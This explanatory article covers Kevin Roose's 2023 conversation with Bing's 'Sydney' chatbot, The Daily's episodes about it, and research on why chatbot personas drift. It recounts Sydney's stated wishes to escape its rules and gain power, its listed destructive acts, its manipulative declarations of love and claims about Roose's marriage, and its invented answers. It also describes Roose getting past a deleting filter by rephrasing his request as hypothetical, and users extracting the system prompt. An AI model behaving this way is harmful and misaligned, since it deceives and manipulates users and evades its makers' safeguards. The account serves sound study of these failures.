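# The Daily on Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing's "Sydney" chatbot, February 2023

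## What happened in Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing?

On the evening of 14 February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent about two hours chatting with a chatbot that Microsoft had added to its Bing search engine a week earlier. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be alive, listed destructive acts that might satisfy it, gave its name as Sydney and said it was in love with him. The Times published the conversation on 16 February, and the paper's news podcast, The Daily, covered it in an episode.

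In an interview with Rufus Griscom for the Next Big Idea Club, about a month after the conversation, Roose said he had first used Bing for ordinary problems, such as where to go on holiday or which electric bikes would fit in his car. He liked the results enough to announce that he was making Bing his default search engine. He was using what he calls its search mode then, and turned to the chat mode, a box where user and program can write back and forth at length, only about a week later.

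### The chatbot and its hidden instructions

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview. Anyone could try sample queries and join a waiting list, while some journalists and other testers got the full product. In its launch post, Microsoft (2023) suggested using the chat feature to plan an anniversary trip or work out whether a particular Ikea loveseat would fit into a Honda Odyssey, but did not suggest having long personal conversations with it.

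Bing's chatbot ran on a language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist*, quotes the AI professor Toby Walsh, who compares such programs to the auto-complete on a phone and says they answer with "what is probable, not what is true." The model came from OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. At launch, Microsoft said only that the model was more powerful than ChatGPT; three months later, Microsoft (2023) named GPT-4 among the models that Bing used.

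Microsoft also began every conversation with instructions, hidden from the user, on how the chatbot should behave. In these instructions, called a system prompt, Microsoft referred to the chatbot throughout as Sydney and told it to identify itself as Bing Search, be positive and engaging, keep its rules confidential, and not disclose the name "Sydney".

The chatbot had already broken that last rule before Roose's conversation with it. On 9 February, Willison (2023) posted several of the instructions, including the one about the name, and credited Kevin Liu, who had got the chatbot to print them. This was weak evidence on its own, because a chatbot asked for its instructions may well make some up. But Microsoft then confirmed that the rules were real, according to BGR, and explained that Sydney was the internal code name of an earlier chat project.

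### From the code name to the shadow self

Roose told the podcaster Derek Thompson, in an interview excerpted by The Ringer, that he had cooked French onion soup, his wife's favourite meal, that evening. After dinner she went to bed and he opened Bing. He had seen screenshots of people testing the limits of what the chatbot would say and wanted to try it himself.

The log of the conversation runs to about 10,000 words and contains 61 turns, each made up of a message from Roose and the chatbot's reply. McGregor (2023) reprinted the log with a commentary in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, on the website of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

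Roose first asked who he was talking to, and the chatbot introduced itself as the chat mode of Bing. When he asked for its internal code name, it said that was confidential. Roose then introduced the name himself in his third message, asking "is it Sydney?" The chatbot asked how he knew, and Roose said the name had been all over the news.

Roose then asked about the chatbot's rules. It would not show them to him, but wrote that it felt good about them. When he asked whether there were any it wished it could change, it answered that there were not and that the Bing team knew what was best for it.

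Then Roose asked the chatbot to imagine having one ability that it lacked. It chose seeing images and videos, and when he asked which single image it would pick, it named the Northern Lights. He went on to ask what it would feel on seeing them, whether it had a lot of anxiety, and what stressed it. The chatbot described itself as calm but wrote in the same reply that people who made harmful requests left it "sad and angry". When Roose asked for an example, it described a user who had asked for a joke at the expense of a group of people, a case that the hidden instructions cover. The log contains no evidence that any such user existed.

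In his fifteenth message, Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's term "shadow self", the part of a person that they repress and hide from the world. Roose wrote that everyone has one and asked what the chatbot's was like. The chatbot summarised some search results about Jung, then mostly rejected the assumption that it had a shadow self. It said it did not think it had human emotions or anything to repress: "I'm just a chat mode." It then speculated that perhaps its shadow self was the part that wanted to see images, wished it could change its rules, or felt stressed. Roose had already asked about each of these subjects, and the chatbot had told him that it did not wish to change its rules.

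Roose replied that he wasn't sure either whether the chatbot had a shadow self, but that if it did, he could imagine it wishing for images and different rules. He asked the chatbot to tap into that feeling and be "as unfiltered as possible".

The chatbot agreed but asked Roose not to judge it, wrote that this was "not the real me" and called the exercise "just an experiment". It then described how it would feel if it had a shadow self. In the lines that became famous, it wrote that it was tired of its rules and of the Bing team, and that it wanted to be free and powerful, escape the chatbox and destroy whatever it liked. It also wrote, "I want to be alive." The reply ended by again attributing all of this to the shadow self.

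Other people left out some of this framing as soon as they retold the story. Pringle (2023), in *‘I want to be alive 😈’*, mentions the plea not to be judged but omits the "experiment" and the "not the real me". The omission matters because, in the log, the chatbot says "I want to be alive" while speaking for a character at Roose's request, one turn after doubting that the character existed.

In the next turn, the chatbot said it wanted to be human, again in response to Roose's prompting. Roose praised it for being honest and vulnerable, asked it to stay in its shadow self a little longer, and asked who it would most like to be if it didn't care about its rules. It chose a human and gave several paragraphs of reasons, including that humans can touch and taste and can change their own laws. When Roose pointed out how much people suffer and asked whether it would really be happier as a human,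 it wrote that it would.

### The destructive fantasies

After a short exchange about who would ask the questions, Roose returned to the shadow self and asked what destructive act might appeal to it. According to a bracketed note in the log, the chatbot wrote a list that included hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. The list then vanished from his screen, and a stock sentence replaced it, saying that the chatbot did not know how to discuss this topic.

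Roose asked twice to see the deleted answer, and the chatbot refused both times. He then rephrased the request, writing that it was purely hypothetical, that nobody was suggesting anyone do anything, and that answering would not break the chatbot's rules. This time the list was not deleted. It included wiping the data on Bing's servers, bullying people from fake accounts, sabotaging other chatbots, and manipulating users into illegal or dangerous acts.

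Roose then asked whether the shadow self wanted something "even more extreme" and what its ultimate fantasy was. According to another bracketed note, the chatbot began to write about manufacturing a deadly virus, making people argue until they killed each other, and stealing nuclear codes, before a second stock sentence replaced that answer too. The virus and the nuclear codes are probably the most repeated details of the evening after the love story, but the only record of them is a description of the deleted text. There is no particular reason to doubt that description, and Roose gave Thompson the same account, but it is weaker evidence than the rest of the log.

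The chatbot then wrote that it felt uncomfortable and wanted to change the topic. Roose asked it "as a friend" to keep going, saying that exploring extreme urges could be healthy. It called him pushy and manipulative. He replied that he was only trying to understand, and that vulnerability is often the key to forming relationships, but it told him to go away and end the conversation. After he apologised, it said it forgave him and agreed when he asked whether they could be friends.

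Roose chose the "lighter topic" that followed, which was the chatbot's favourite employees at Microsoft and OpenAI. It named the two chief executives, Satya Nadella and Sam Altman, and then the language model GPT-3. Roose asked for the names of lower-level staff, and it gave Alice, Bob and Carol and listed their hobbies. He asked for surnames, and it gave Smith, Jones and Lee. When he said he couldn't find these people on the companies' websites, the chatbot said they used false names to hide their identities from it.

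Roose wrote that this wasn't fair and asked the chatbot how it felt, though he could have treated the claim as an obvious invention. The chatbot replied that it felt used and lied to. He suggested that its makers were probably afraid it would become too powerful and betray them, and the chatbot adopted that idea almost word for word.

Next Roose asked what it could do without any rules. It wrote that it could hack into any system on the internet. According to the log's third note of a deleted answer, the chatbot explained that it would do this by persuading bank employees to hand over customer information and nuclear plant staff to give up access codes. Roose asked it to repeat the answer without breaking its rules. It replied without describing any method, and ended by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked it.

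### The declaration of love

"i trust you and i like you!" Roose wrote back. It was his forty-second message, and it answered a question he had just read.

The chatbot told Roose that he was one of its favourite users and that he made it feel alive. It then offered to ask him a question, tell him a secret or give him a hug. Roose said any of them would do, but suggested starting with a secret it had never told anyone. It spent a whole reply building up to the secret and checking that he wanted to hear it. When he said yes, it told him that it was not Bing: "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you."

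Roose partly prompted the chatbot's declaration of love. He asked for a confession, though the chatbot had offered one first, and by then he had called himself its friend, admired its vulnerability and sided with it against its makers. He contributed a good deal to the intimate tone, but the chatbot was the one to bring up romantic love. Roose never raised love or romance in those 44 messages. He came closest with the remark about relationships, which he made while trying to keep the chatbot talking about its dark fantasies.

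The other half of the secret was the chatbot's name, which Roose already knew. He told Thompson that the chatbot "revealed to me that its name was Sydney", but in the log he supplies the name himself more than forty turns earlier. Pringle's "pick-up artist" article also gets the order of events wrong, putting the secret before the question about the shadow self.

Roose has also given different accounts of when the declaration came. He told Thompson that the love talk was the last third of the conversation, but told Griscom that it started about halfway through. The account he gave Thompson fits the reply count better, since 18 of the 61 replies come from the declaration onward. The log has no timestamps, so the declaration could still have come halfway through the two hours.

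Roose stayed with the subject for a few turns. He said he believed the chatbot and asked why it was pretending to be Bing, then why it loved him. It wrote that it loved him because he was the first person who had ever talked to it. He replied that this was untrue and that they had only just met. He told it this was "pretty weird" and asked whether it was love-bombing him, meaning showering him with affection to manipulate him. It answered that it wanted to "love-learn" him.

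Roose then tried to change the subject by asking how the chatbot felt about its new responsibilities in a search engine. It wrote that it hated them and cared only about him. When he pointed out that it didn't know his name, it claimed to know his soul. He said he was getting uncomfortable and asked for a new topic. The chatbot apologised and proposed talking about love.

The chatbot made claims about Roose's marriage after he mentioned it as a reason to stop. "You're married, but you're not happy," it replied, and claimed that he and his spouse did not love each other. Roose answered that they were happily married and had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner. The chatbot called the dinner boring and insisted that he was in love with Sydney and needed to be with it. Roose later told Griscom that it was trying to break up his marriage, which is a fair reading of the conversation, although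 the chatbot never explicitly tells him in the log to leave his wife.

Roose assured Sydney that he was not in love with it. When he changed the subject to films, it wrote that it wanted to watch romantic ones with him. When he asked about programming languages, it listed Python, C++ and Java, then complained that it did not know the language of love.

Roose's request to switch back into search mode and help him buy a rake did work. The chatbot returned a long, sober answer about materials, handles and types of lawn debris. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) correctly reports that it then became tender again, but omits Roose's prompt. After the rake advice, the chatbot asked whether he wanted to talk about something else, and Roose wrote, "no, but i get the feeling you do." The chatbot accepted the invitation in the last reply in the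 log, writing that it did not want to bother him, that it wanted to be his friend "and maybe more", and that it wanted to love him and be loved back.

On Hard Fork, the Times technology podcast he hosted with Casey Newton, Roose called the experience "extremely disturbing" and said that thinking about it had kept him awake. He told Griscom that he had known all along that the program was not sentient and had no feelings, but that the evening had been no less eerie for it.

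## What did The Daily broadcast, and what was Michael Barbaro's part?

Roose appeared on The Daily twice in the week of his conversation with Sydney, first to discuss whether Microsoft's new search engine was any good and then to describe the conversation. The episode list for The New York Times' *The Daily* (2023) dates the first appearance to Wednesday 15 February (31 minutes) and the second to Friday 17 February (29 minutes). Thursday's episode covered the earthquake in Syria. On Sunday 19 February, the Times ran an episode of Hard Fork, just over an hour long, in The Daily's feed.

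Two days was a quick return for a guest. Among the other guests the Times names in that list between early February and mid-March, Adam Liptak, its Supreme Court correspondent, returned soonest, after a week. Barnard College reported that the programme had over two million downloads a day in 2022, more than four times the audience of the weekday print paper.

### Wednesday: Barbaro asks for the case

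The New York Times presented Bing as a product to assess in its show notes for Wednesday's episode, *The Online Search Wars*. The Times wrote that Bing had long been "kind of a punchline" in the tech world, and that Microsoft was now promising the new version would change web search for billions of users. It then asked, "How does that claim hold up?" For background, it pointed listeners to an article about the launch as Microsoft's "iPhone moment" and a Hard Fork interview with Sam Altman and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. The Times did not mention Sydney in the notes.

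Barbaro opened the episode by telling Roose that he was "very skeptical" of a second AI breakthrough in two months and asking him to make his case. ChatGPT had come out at the end of November. Roose had already announced his switch to Bing.

It is hard to know how literally to take Barbaro's scepticism, because part of his job is to ask what a listener with no special knowledge would ask. Nieman Lab's *Newsonomics* (2017), a profile and interview from the programme's first year, describes him as in effect "the voice of the Times' readers", more curious about why and how than about what and when. In the interview, Barbaro said that nobody could study every subject the show covers, and that he didn't have to because the reporters were the authorities.

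Barbaro prepares for his interviews, though. On a normal day in 2017, he said, the team met at about 10:15 a.m. to choose a story, then spent between half an hour and two hours discussing how to tell it. He and a couple of producers then called the reporter to brainstorm before drafting their questions. They planned where the story might begin and end, although he said the interview could change that. After the interview, the producers edited the recording heavily.

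If the team prepared Wednesday's episode in the same way, Barbaro already knew roughly what Roose would argue when he asked him to make his case. His doubt may still have been sincere, and many listeners must have shared it after two months of news about ChatGPT. But his opening is better evidence of how the team wanted to begin the story than of what he privately thought of Bing.

Barbaro said that the team tried to record between one and four in the afternoon and usually finished between seven and nine in the evening, for release at six the next morning. Interviews sometimes ran much later, he said. On that schedule, he and Roose most likely recorded Wednesday's episode before Roose began chatting with Sydney on the evening of 14 February. If so, the episode released the morning after that conversation contained an assessment of Bing that Roose had given before it.

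For Friday's episode the Times kept Wednesday's title and added "Got Scary. Fast." Roose had changed his mind about whether the product was safe to release to the public, but not about how capable it was. In an interview published four days later, he told Thompson (2023) that it was the most advanced conversational AI he had ever encountered. So he never took back his answer to Barbaro's original question, whether this was a breakthrough at all. Anyone who had heard both episodes also knew that the alarm came from someone who had advocated for the product on Wednesday, which probably made it more persuasive.

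### Friday: "Something is not right"

The New York Times' notes for *The Online Search Wars Got Scary. Fast* begin with a sentence on Microsoft and OpenAI. They then describe how Roose had a two-hour conversation with the chatbot on Valentine's Day, after dinner with his wife. According to the notes, the chatbot "revealed that it identified as Sydney", said it wanted to be human, declared its love for Roose and told him to leave his wife.

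The notes end with two remarks Roose made on the programme: there was "something going on here that I don't think Microsoft intended", and "Something is not right." The first is easier to support. Microsoft's hidden instructions called for positive, on-topic answers, and Roose told Thompson that when he took the conversation to the company before publishing, people there were clearly surprised and had not anticipated this kind of use. The second remark is much vaguer, and whether it was sound depends on why the chatbot wrote what it did.

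Roose's experience suited The Daily unusually well. When the podcast launched, Barbaro told Owen (2017), in *With its new daily podcast, The New York Times attempts to break*, that he wanted journalists to be "grappling with it in real time" and talking about their process, as an alternative to formal, voice-of-God newsreading. In PBS's *Michael Barbaro*, he similarly argues that hearing a journalist grapple aloud with a story changes the audience's relationship with both. Most reporters on the programme discuss events that happened to other people, but Roose was the only human participant in the conversation he described.

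That gives the host more to do than usual. When a reporter describes a war or a court case, editors and other sources have already tested the account. Here the obvious test was to ask Roose what he had typed before each of the chatbot's famous lines. A host who stands in for the listener is well placed to ask that, since it takes no technical knowledge. But Barbaro was questioning a colleague. He told Nieman Lab that there was a lot of goodwill and warmth between him and the reporters, and that listeners could hear it. That warmth is part of the show's appeal, but it may not help him challenge a reporter's account.

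Barbaro's part on Friday is less clear than his part on Wednesday. The Times credits him as host in its general description of the podcast, so he presumably asked the questions again. But Sabrina Tavernise had been a co-host since at least 2022, and in its notes for this episode the Times names only the guest and quotes nothing the host said.

Barbaro's reactions would be worth knowing because they guide the audience. He told Nieman Lab that Lisa Tobin, the executive producer, had taught him that listeners don't know they can laugh until the host does. She had also encouraged him to embrace the small affirming sounds he makes while people talk. Bing's declaration of love, followed by advice about rakes, is both funny and eerie, and the host's reaction could lead listeners to hear it as one or the other.

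### How the show notes compare with the log

The show notes cover a 29-minute programme in a few sentences, and the broadcast may have supplied context that they lack. Comparing the notes with the log therefore cannot settle how fairly Roose told the story on air. There is some reason to think he gave the context. Mollman (2023), writing the day after the episode, noted that Roose admitted trying to push the system out of its comfort zone. Roose also told Thompson, unprompted, about his question on the shadow self.

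The word "revealed" is the weakest part of the notes, because Roose had supplied the name Sydney himself. Roose had used the word before The Daily did, writing in his introduction to the published conversation that the chatbot revealed that it identified "not as Bing but as Sydney".

That longer version is somewhat closer to the log, because it includes the chatbot's denial that it was Bing, which was the only new part of its secret. The chatbot wrote that it was only pretending to be Bing because OpenAI and Microsoft wanted it to, and that it was really "a chat mode of OpenAI Codex", a model for writing computer code. But the first line of the hidden instructions, as McGregor reprints them, defines Sydney as "the chat mode of Microsoft Bing search". To "reveal" something normally means to disclose a truth, and what the chatbot added to the name was almost certainly made up.

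The chatbot did write that it wanted to be human, but Roose had asked it to speak for its shadow self, and it answered, "I think being a human would satisfy my shadow self." It also attributed its next reply, about being happier as a human, to the shadow self. It does not repeat the wish in the last third of the log, when it has stopped speaking for the shadow self and declares its love as Sydney. By leaving out the shadow self, the Times presented an answer given in character as a plain statement of desire.

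The notes are accurate about the declaration of love. The chatbot told Roose at length that it loved him, and continued after he had asked it to stop. In his introduction to the log, Roose wrote that the declaration came "out of nowhere", a phrase he had also used to the chatbot while asking whether it had an ulterior motive. The Times left the phrase out of the notes, which are better without it because Roose had asked for a secret just before the declaration.

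The last claim, that the chatbot told Roose he should leave his wife, is a paraphrase. It would mislead few readers about what the chatbot was suggesting, but someone who has read only the notes would expect to find that instruction in the log, and it isn't there.

These sentences all leave out Roose's side of the conversation. In the notes, he has dinner and the chatbot then makes a series of announcements to him. Paris Marx, a technology critic, told Loewinger in *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine* that Roose's written account misled people by ascribing intentions to the chatbot. A summary that keeps "wanted" and "revealed" but drops Roose's questions is open to the same complaint.

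The Times left some of the most frightening material out of the episode notes, which is surprising for an episode with "scary" in its title. The notes describe a lovesick chatbot but don't mention the destructive acts it had listed, which involved a deadly virus, nuclear codes and hacking. The Times also put a link to the full conversation at the top of the background reading, so listeners could check what Roose had asked. Below it was an article on other users' "surprising and unnerving" exchanges with Bing, so listeners could at least see that Roose was not the only one to have such an experience.

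### Sunday: Hard Fork in The Daily's feed

On Sunday, The New York Times gave Daily listeners the latest Hard Fork as a special episode. The Times introduced it by recalling that Roose had stopped by twice that week to discuss the chatbot's debut "and the creepy things that transpired". It said he and Casey Newton would explain why the tool seemed "more powerful — and more unsettling" than they had first believed. That wording matches how Roose's position changed between Wednesday and Friday, and it applies to Newton as well.

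Hard Fork's notes for the New York Times episode *The Bing Who Loved Me + Elon Rewrites the Algorithm* are more playful. They open with the chatbot's line "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you" and its kiss-blowing emoji, then describe a conversation that "turns romantic and bizarre". Like Friday's notes, they put the love story first and leave out the destructive fantasies. They also link to Roose's article with the comment that Bing "appeared to have a split personality". "Appeared" is more careful than Friday's "revealed" because it describes only how the chatbot came across.

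Only part of the hour-long Hard Fork episode was about Bing. The rest covered Elon Musk's efforts to get more attention for his own Twitter posts and the declining quality of online advertising. Roose co-hosted Hard Fork and discussed Bing there with another technology journalist, while on The Daily he was a guest, answering a host who asks questions on behalf of people who don't follow technology.

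## Why did the chatbot talk this way?

Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could inspect the model behind Bing, so explanations of what it wrote to Roose must rely on the log, other users' conversations and later research into other models. Microsoft blamed long chats. Sean McGregor, who reprinted the log, thought the chatbot had simply built on Roose's prompts, while some AI safety researchers suspected that the companies had trained the model badly. These explanations are compatible, but they imply different things about which other users should have run into trouble.

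### Long conversations

The earliest explanation came in Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The company thought that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking.

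The length of Roose's conversation fits this well. His question about the shadow self was his fifteenth message, and the chatbot did become repetitive. Of the 15 replies it sent from its declaration of love until Roose asked about rakes, 14 end with "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?"

The chatbot showed less sign of confusion. It understood Roose's 59th message, a request for help with a rake. It had also understood his earlier questions about films and programming languages, and responded to each before returning to the subject of love.

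Mirroring explains the first two-thirds of the conversation better than the last third. Roose was warm and confiding when he asked about the shadow self, and the chatbot answered in the same tone. After it declared its love for him, he became sceptical and then uncomfortable, and the chatbot copied his wording but reversed his meaning. When he promised that he was not in love with it, it replied, "I promise you, you are in love with me!"

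Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it. In a later post, it reported that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. But Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR, in the story WHYY carried, that the preview had reached about a million testers. If each of them had held one chat, 1% would be 10,000 long conversations. Most were presumably harmless, but that is too many for Microsoft to treat long chats as a fluke.

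### The chatbot as an improviser

McGregor compares the chatbot to an actor in improvised comedy who follows the rule "Yes. And...", accepting whatever premise a partner offers and building on it. A language model does something similar when it continues a text.

On this account, Microsoft's hidden instructions were only the opening premise, and every later message competed with them. McGregor uses ChatGPT to demonstrate the problem. He told it never to reply with the phrase "two bits", and it agreed. When he then typed "Shave and a haircut...", it completed the jingle with "two bits".

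McGregor reads the shadow-self exchange in the same way. Roose asked the program to combine dark personality traits with being a chatbot. McGregor explains that a language model represents words mathematically, so that "Paris" minus "French" plus "English" comes out near "London". Similarly, he argues, adding darkness to a chatbot leads towards the rogue machines of science fiction, and those stories then guide a program that imitates existing text. In his view, Roose's messages were "programming Sydney's identity."

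The log supports this reading. When Roose rephrased his question about destructive acts, the chatbot repeated his disclaimers almost word for word before producing the list.

To explain the chatbot's reluctance, McGregor also infers that a separate program monitored its output and replaced unsafe answers with stock refusals. If Microsoft left those refusals in the conversation, the chatbot would have continued from them as if they were its own words, until Roose's further messages outweighed them. This is a plausible guess about Microsoft's software. When Roose asked why it had stopped answering, the chatbot wrote that it had felt uncomfortable, which looks like an invented reason for something another program had done.

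He says much less about the declaration of love. He calls it a common type of conversation on the internet and says the earlier messages had primed the chatbot to get stuck in it.

In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), Roine, Refsum and Rettberg of the University of Bergen argue that chatbots draw on "masterplots", story templates that recur throughout a culture, and give the user a role in them. In their reading, Roose supplied the plot of the machine that rebels when he suggested that the chatbot's makers feared its power. His "i trust you and i like you!" then switched the plot to a love story. They argue that the rake request interrupted the love story because Roose was now addressing the chatbot as a tool rather than a person.

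Roine and colleagues also amend the comparison with improvisation. They call the chatbot's principle "yes, and yes" because chatbots keep validating the user, whereas actors develop a scene partly by resisting each other. That describes much of the conversation, but not the part people remember best, when Roose said he was happily married and the chatbot told him he wasn't.

The most likely reason is that the chatbot was also building on its own replies. By then it had written dozens of short paragraphs about love, while Roose had mostly answered in a line or two, so his objections made up a small part of the text the model was continuing. Roine and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot magnifies patterns in the user's messages. In this conversation, the chatbot seems to have magnified patterns in its own messages.

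The chatbot also drew on its hidden instructions. Microsoft had told Sydney that its responses should be "informative, visual, logical, and actionable". When the chatbot confessed that it was not really Bing, it denied being a system that gives such responses, using the same four adjectives in the same order. Neither it nor Roose had used the phrase before. McGregor suggests that the software probably started to drop text in such a long conversation, but unless the model had memorised the phrase in training, the instructions were still in its input at turn 44.

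The improvisation account can't explain on its own why this chatbot went along with Roose and then refused to drop the subject. McGregor claims that the hidden rules, the earlier messages and the statistics of human speech online can explain every reply in the log, but they could have explained a polite refusal just as well. We also need to know how the companies had trained the chatbot.

### A poorly trained model

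Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, discussed the chatbot's training in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, posted on 15 February, the day before the Times published Roose's conversation. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, and a "misaligned" system doesn't. Hubinger's evidence was other users' screenshots.

Hubinger was surprised at how bad Bing's fine-tuning appeared to be. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a general text predictor into a well-behaved assistant. Many of Bing's failures seemed new, or worse than ChatGPT's, and he did not know why. His "scary hypothesis" was that Bing ran on a new, larger model, and that such failures are harder to remove from more capable models. He cited some evidence for this from his own earlier research.

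He was right to suspect a new model. GeekWire reported that Microsoft confirmed in March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, that the Bing preview had been using an early version of it all along.

That doesn't show that the model's size was the problem, and too little fine-tuning is the simpler explanation. OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft before the launch that the model needed more training, and it put GPT-4 into ChatGPT in March without a comparable run of hostile replies. The training data may also have mattered. In The Star's *Angry Bing chatbot just mimicking humans, say experts* (2023), Laurent Daudet, a co-founder of the French AI company LightOn, suggests that the chatbot had learned from exchanges that turned aggressive, though he was speculating.

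A model can be misaligned in Hubinger's sense without having any plans. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky guessed that Bing was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, rather than pursuing its own goals. If so, the model was doing what McGregor describes, and the companies had failed to train out the behavior Hubinger describes.

### Did Roose get what he asked for?

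Roose asked the chatbot for a shadow self, an extreme fantasy and a secret, and it provided all three. Other users got hostile replies without asking for anything of the kind, which weakens the case for putting most of the blame on him.

In one of Hubinger's examples, a user asked where the new Avatar film was showing nearby. The chatbot insisted it was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and wrote, "You have not been a good user." Newspapers were cautious about such screenshots, and The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* calls this an "alleged conversation". Hubinger was not certain that every example was real either, but he thought they shared too many quirks, such as the repetition, for a human to have faked them easily.

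Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, described his own case to NPR, which makes it harder to doubt. He was testing Bing when it started complaining about past news coverage of its errors. It then called him ugly, short and overweight, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

Marvin von Hagen had given the chatbot more material to respond to by posting its hidden instructions on Twitter. When he later asked what it thought of him, it found the tweet and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality." It also told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you." In *AI #1*, a round-up of these encounters, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says this exchange arguably started it all.

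Bing could search the web during a conversation, so a search result could supply a premise that the user had never typed. This helps the improvisation account explain the von Hagen case and perhaps the O'Brien case. It helps less with the Avatar case, where the user provoked Bing only by giving the correct date.

People post the screenshots that shock them, so these examples are weak evidence of how often Bing turned hostile. They also show anger rather than love. But they do weaken the objection, because Roose's questions explain the subjects of his conversation much better than they explain why the chatbot would argue with a user about plain facts, such as the year or the state of Roose's marriage.

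### The complaint from India

The earliest known complaint of this kind came well before the launch. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a post that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta reported that a chatbot called Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called Gupta "either delusional or paranoid." *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) points out that this was a week before the release of ChatGPT.

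Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them. But the company confirmed that it had begun testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India in late 2020, using earlier models, and said the tests had informed its work on the new Bing. It isn't clear which model Gupta was talking to. If it was one of the older ones, GPT-4's size cannot be the whole explanation.

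The complaint does not fit well with Roose's report that people at Microsoft were clearly surprised by his conversation. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab." Mehdi told NPR that the company had not expected testers to hold hours-long conversations that turned personal.

They may well have been sincere, since Gupta had complained about rudeness, not romantic advances. Still, a user had described Sydney's hostility on Microsoft's own website almost twelve weeks before Roose's conversation. Ben Schmidt of the information cartography firm Nomic, who drew attention to the post in February, said the Microsoft representative who replied had "no idea what's going on." The complaint probably never reached anyone who could have understood it, which would make the surprise genuine but isn't much of an excuse.

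### Unpredictable, but not sentient

The Day reports that some people thought Bing had achieved a level of sentience, the capacity to have experiences of one's own, because of its desires, opinions and clear personality.

The chatbot's unpredictability is poor evidence that it had feelings, since many things surprise their makers without feeling anything. Its own statements are poor evidence too. It told Roose that he was the first person who had ever talked to it, and it vouched for colleagues named Alice, Bob and Carol. A program that produces likely text will claim to have feelings when that fits the conversation, whether or not it has any.

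Roose and Newton returned to the subject in a later episode of Hard Fork. In the episode notes, The New York Times wrote that Bing "isn't sentient" but is "more than glorified autocomplete." Both claims are reasonable. The comparison with autocomplete, which Toby Walsh had also made, describes the output accurately but gives a poor idea of what producing it involves. To continue Roose's conversation plausibly, a model has to keep track of who is speaking, in what mood and in what kind of story. Researchers have since found signs of such tracking inside other models.

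### Why chatbot personalities drift

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three openly available models whose internal activity they could measure. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activity as it answered a standard set of questions. The main difference between the characters was how closely they resembled the model's default personality, a helpful assistant. The researchers subtracted the characters' average activity from the assistant's average to get a direction, the "Assistant Axis", along which they could measure how far a model had moved from its default personality.

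They then had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The messages that caused drift resemble Roose's. They included demands that the model reflect on its own workings, requests to describe its experience, and messages confiding emotions. Practical questions kept the model in its usual character. Where a reply fell on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, whose content accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation. That content accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

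That fits Roose's request for help buying a rake, which immediately brought back the search assistant. It also counts against Microsoft's emphasis on conversation length, because coding conversations with the same turn limit barely drifted.

Conversation length may matter more for a personality that a company sets through written instructions, as Microsoft did with Sydney. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Li and colleagues had LLaMA-2-70B chat with itself and found significant drift within eight rounds. Li's team attributed this to the model's declining attention to its instructions as the conversation went on, according to Lu and colleagues.

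Drifting makes harm more likely, though it is not always harmful. In a separate test on role-playing, Lu and colleagues found that the further a model's first reply was from the assistant, the more often it answered a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. In two of the models, they also tried raising the activity to a set point on the axis whenever it fell below that point. On prompts designed to make the models adopt harmful characters, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. However, none of the three models was among the most advanced, and simulated users may not behave like real ones.

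Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They used a language model to label the messages, and it agreed with human raters about 78% of the time on a sample. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Romantic interest from either side also predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long.

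These correlations come from an unrepresentative group, and they don't show whether intimacy prolongs conversations or long conversations produce intimacy. Roose is also a poor match for the users who declared their love, because he never expressed romantic interest, though he did treat the chatbot as a person. When users in Moore and colleagues' study did that, their chatbot was 2.3 times as likely to misrepresent itself as sentient, but only 1.5 times as likely to express romantic interest. If Bing was at all similar, Roose's friendliness made a declaration of love somewhat more likely, but he had little reason to expect one.

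## How did the story spread, and what did it change?

Bing already had a reputation for odd behaviour when Roose opened the chat window on 14 February. Willison's timeline of the launch period lists an Ars Technica article from 10 February on how users had extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions, and another from 14 February on its wild reaction to being shown an Ars Technica article. Fortune published Pringle's *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (2023) at 12:16 p.m. Eastern time that day, hours before Roose's conversation.

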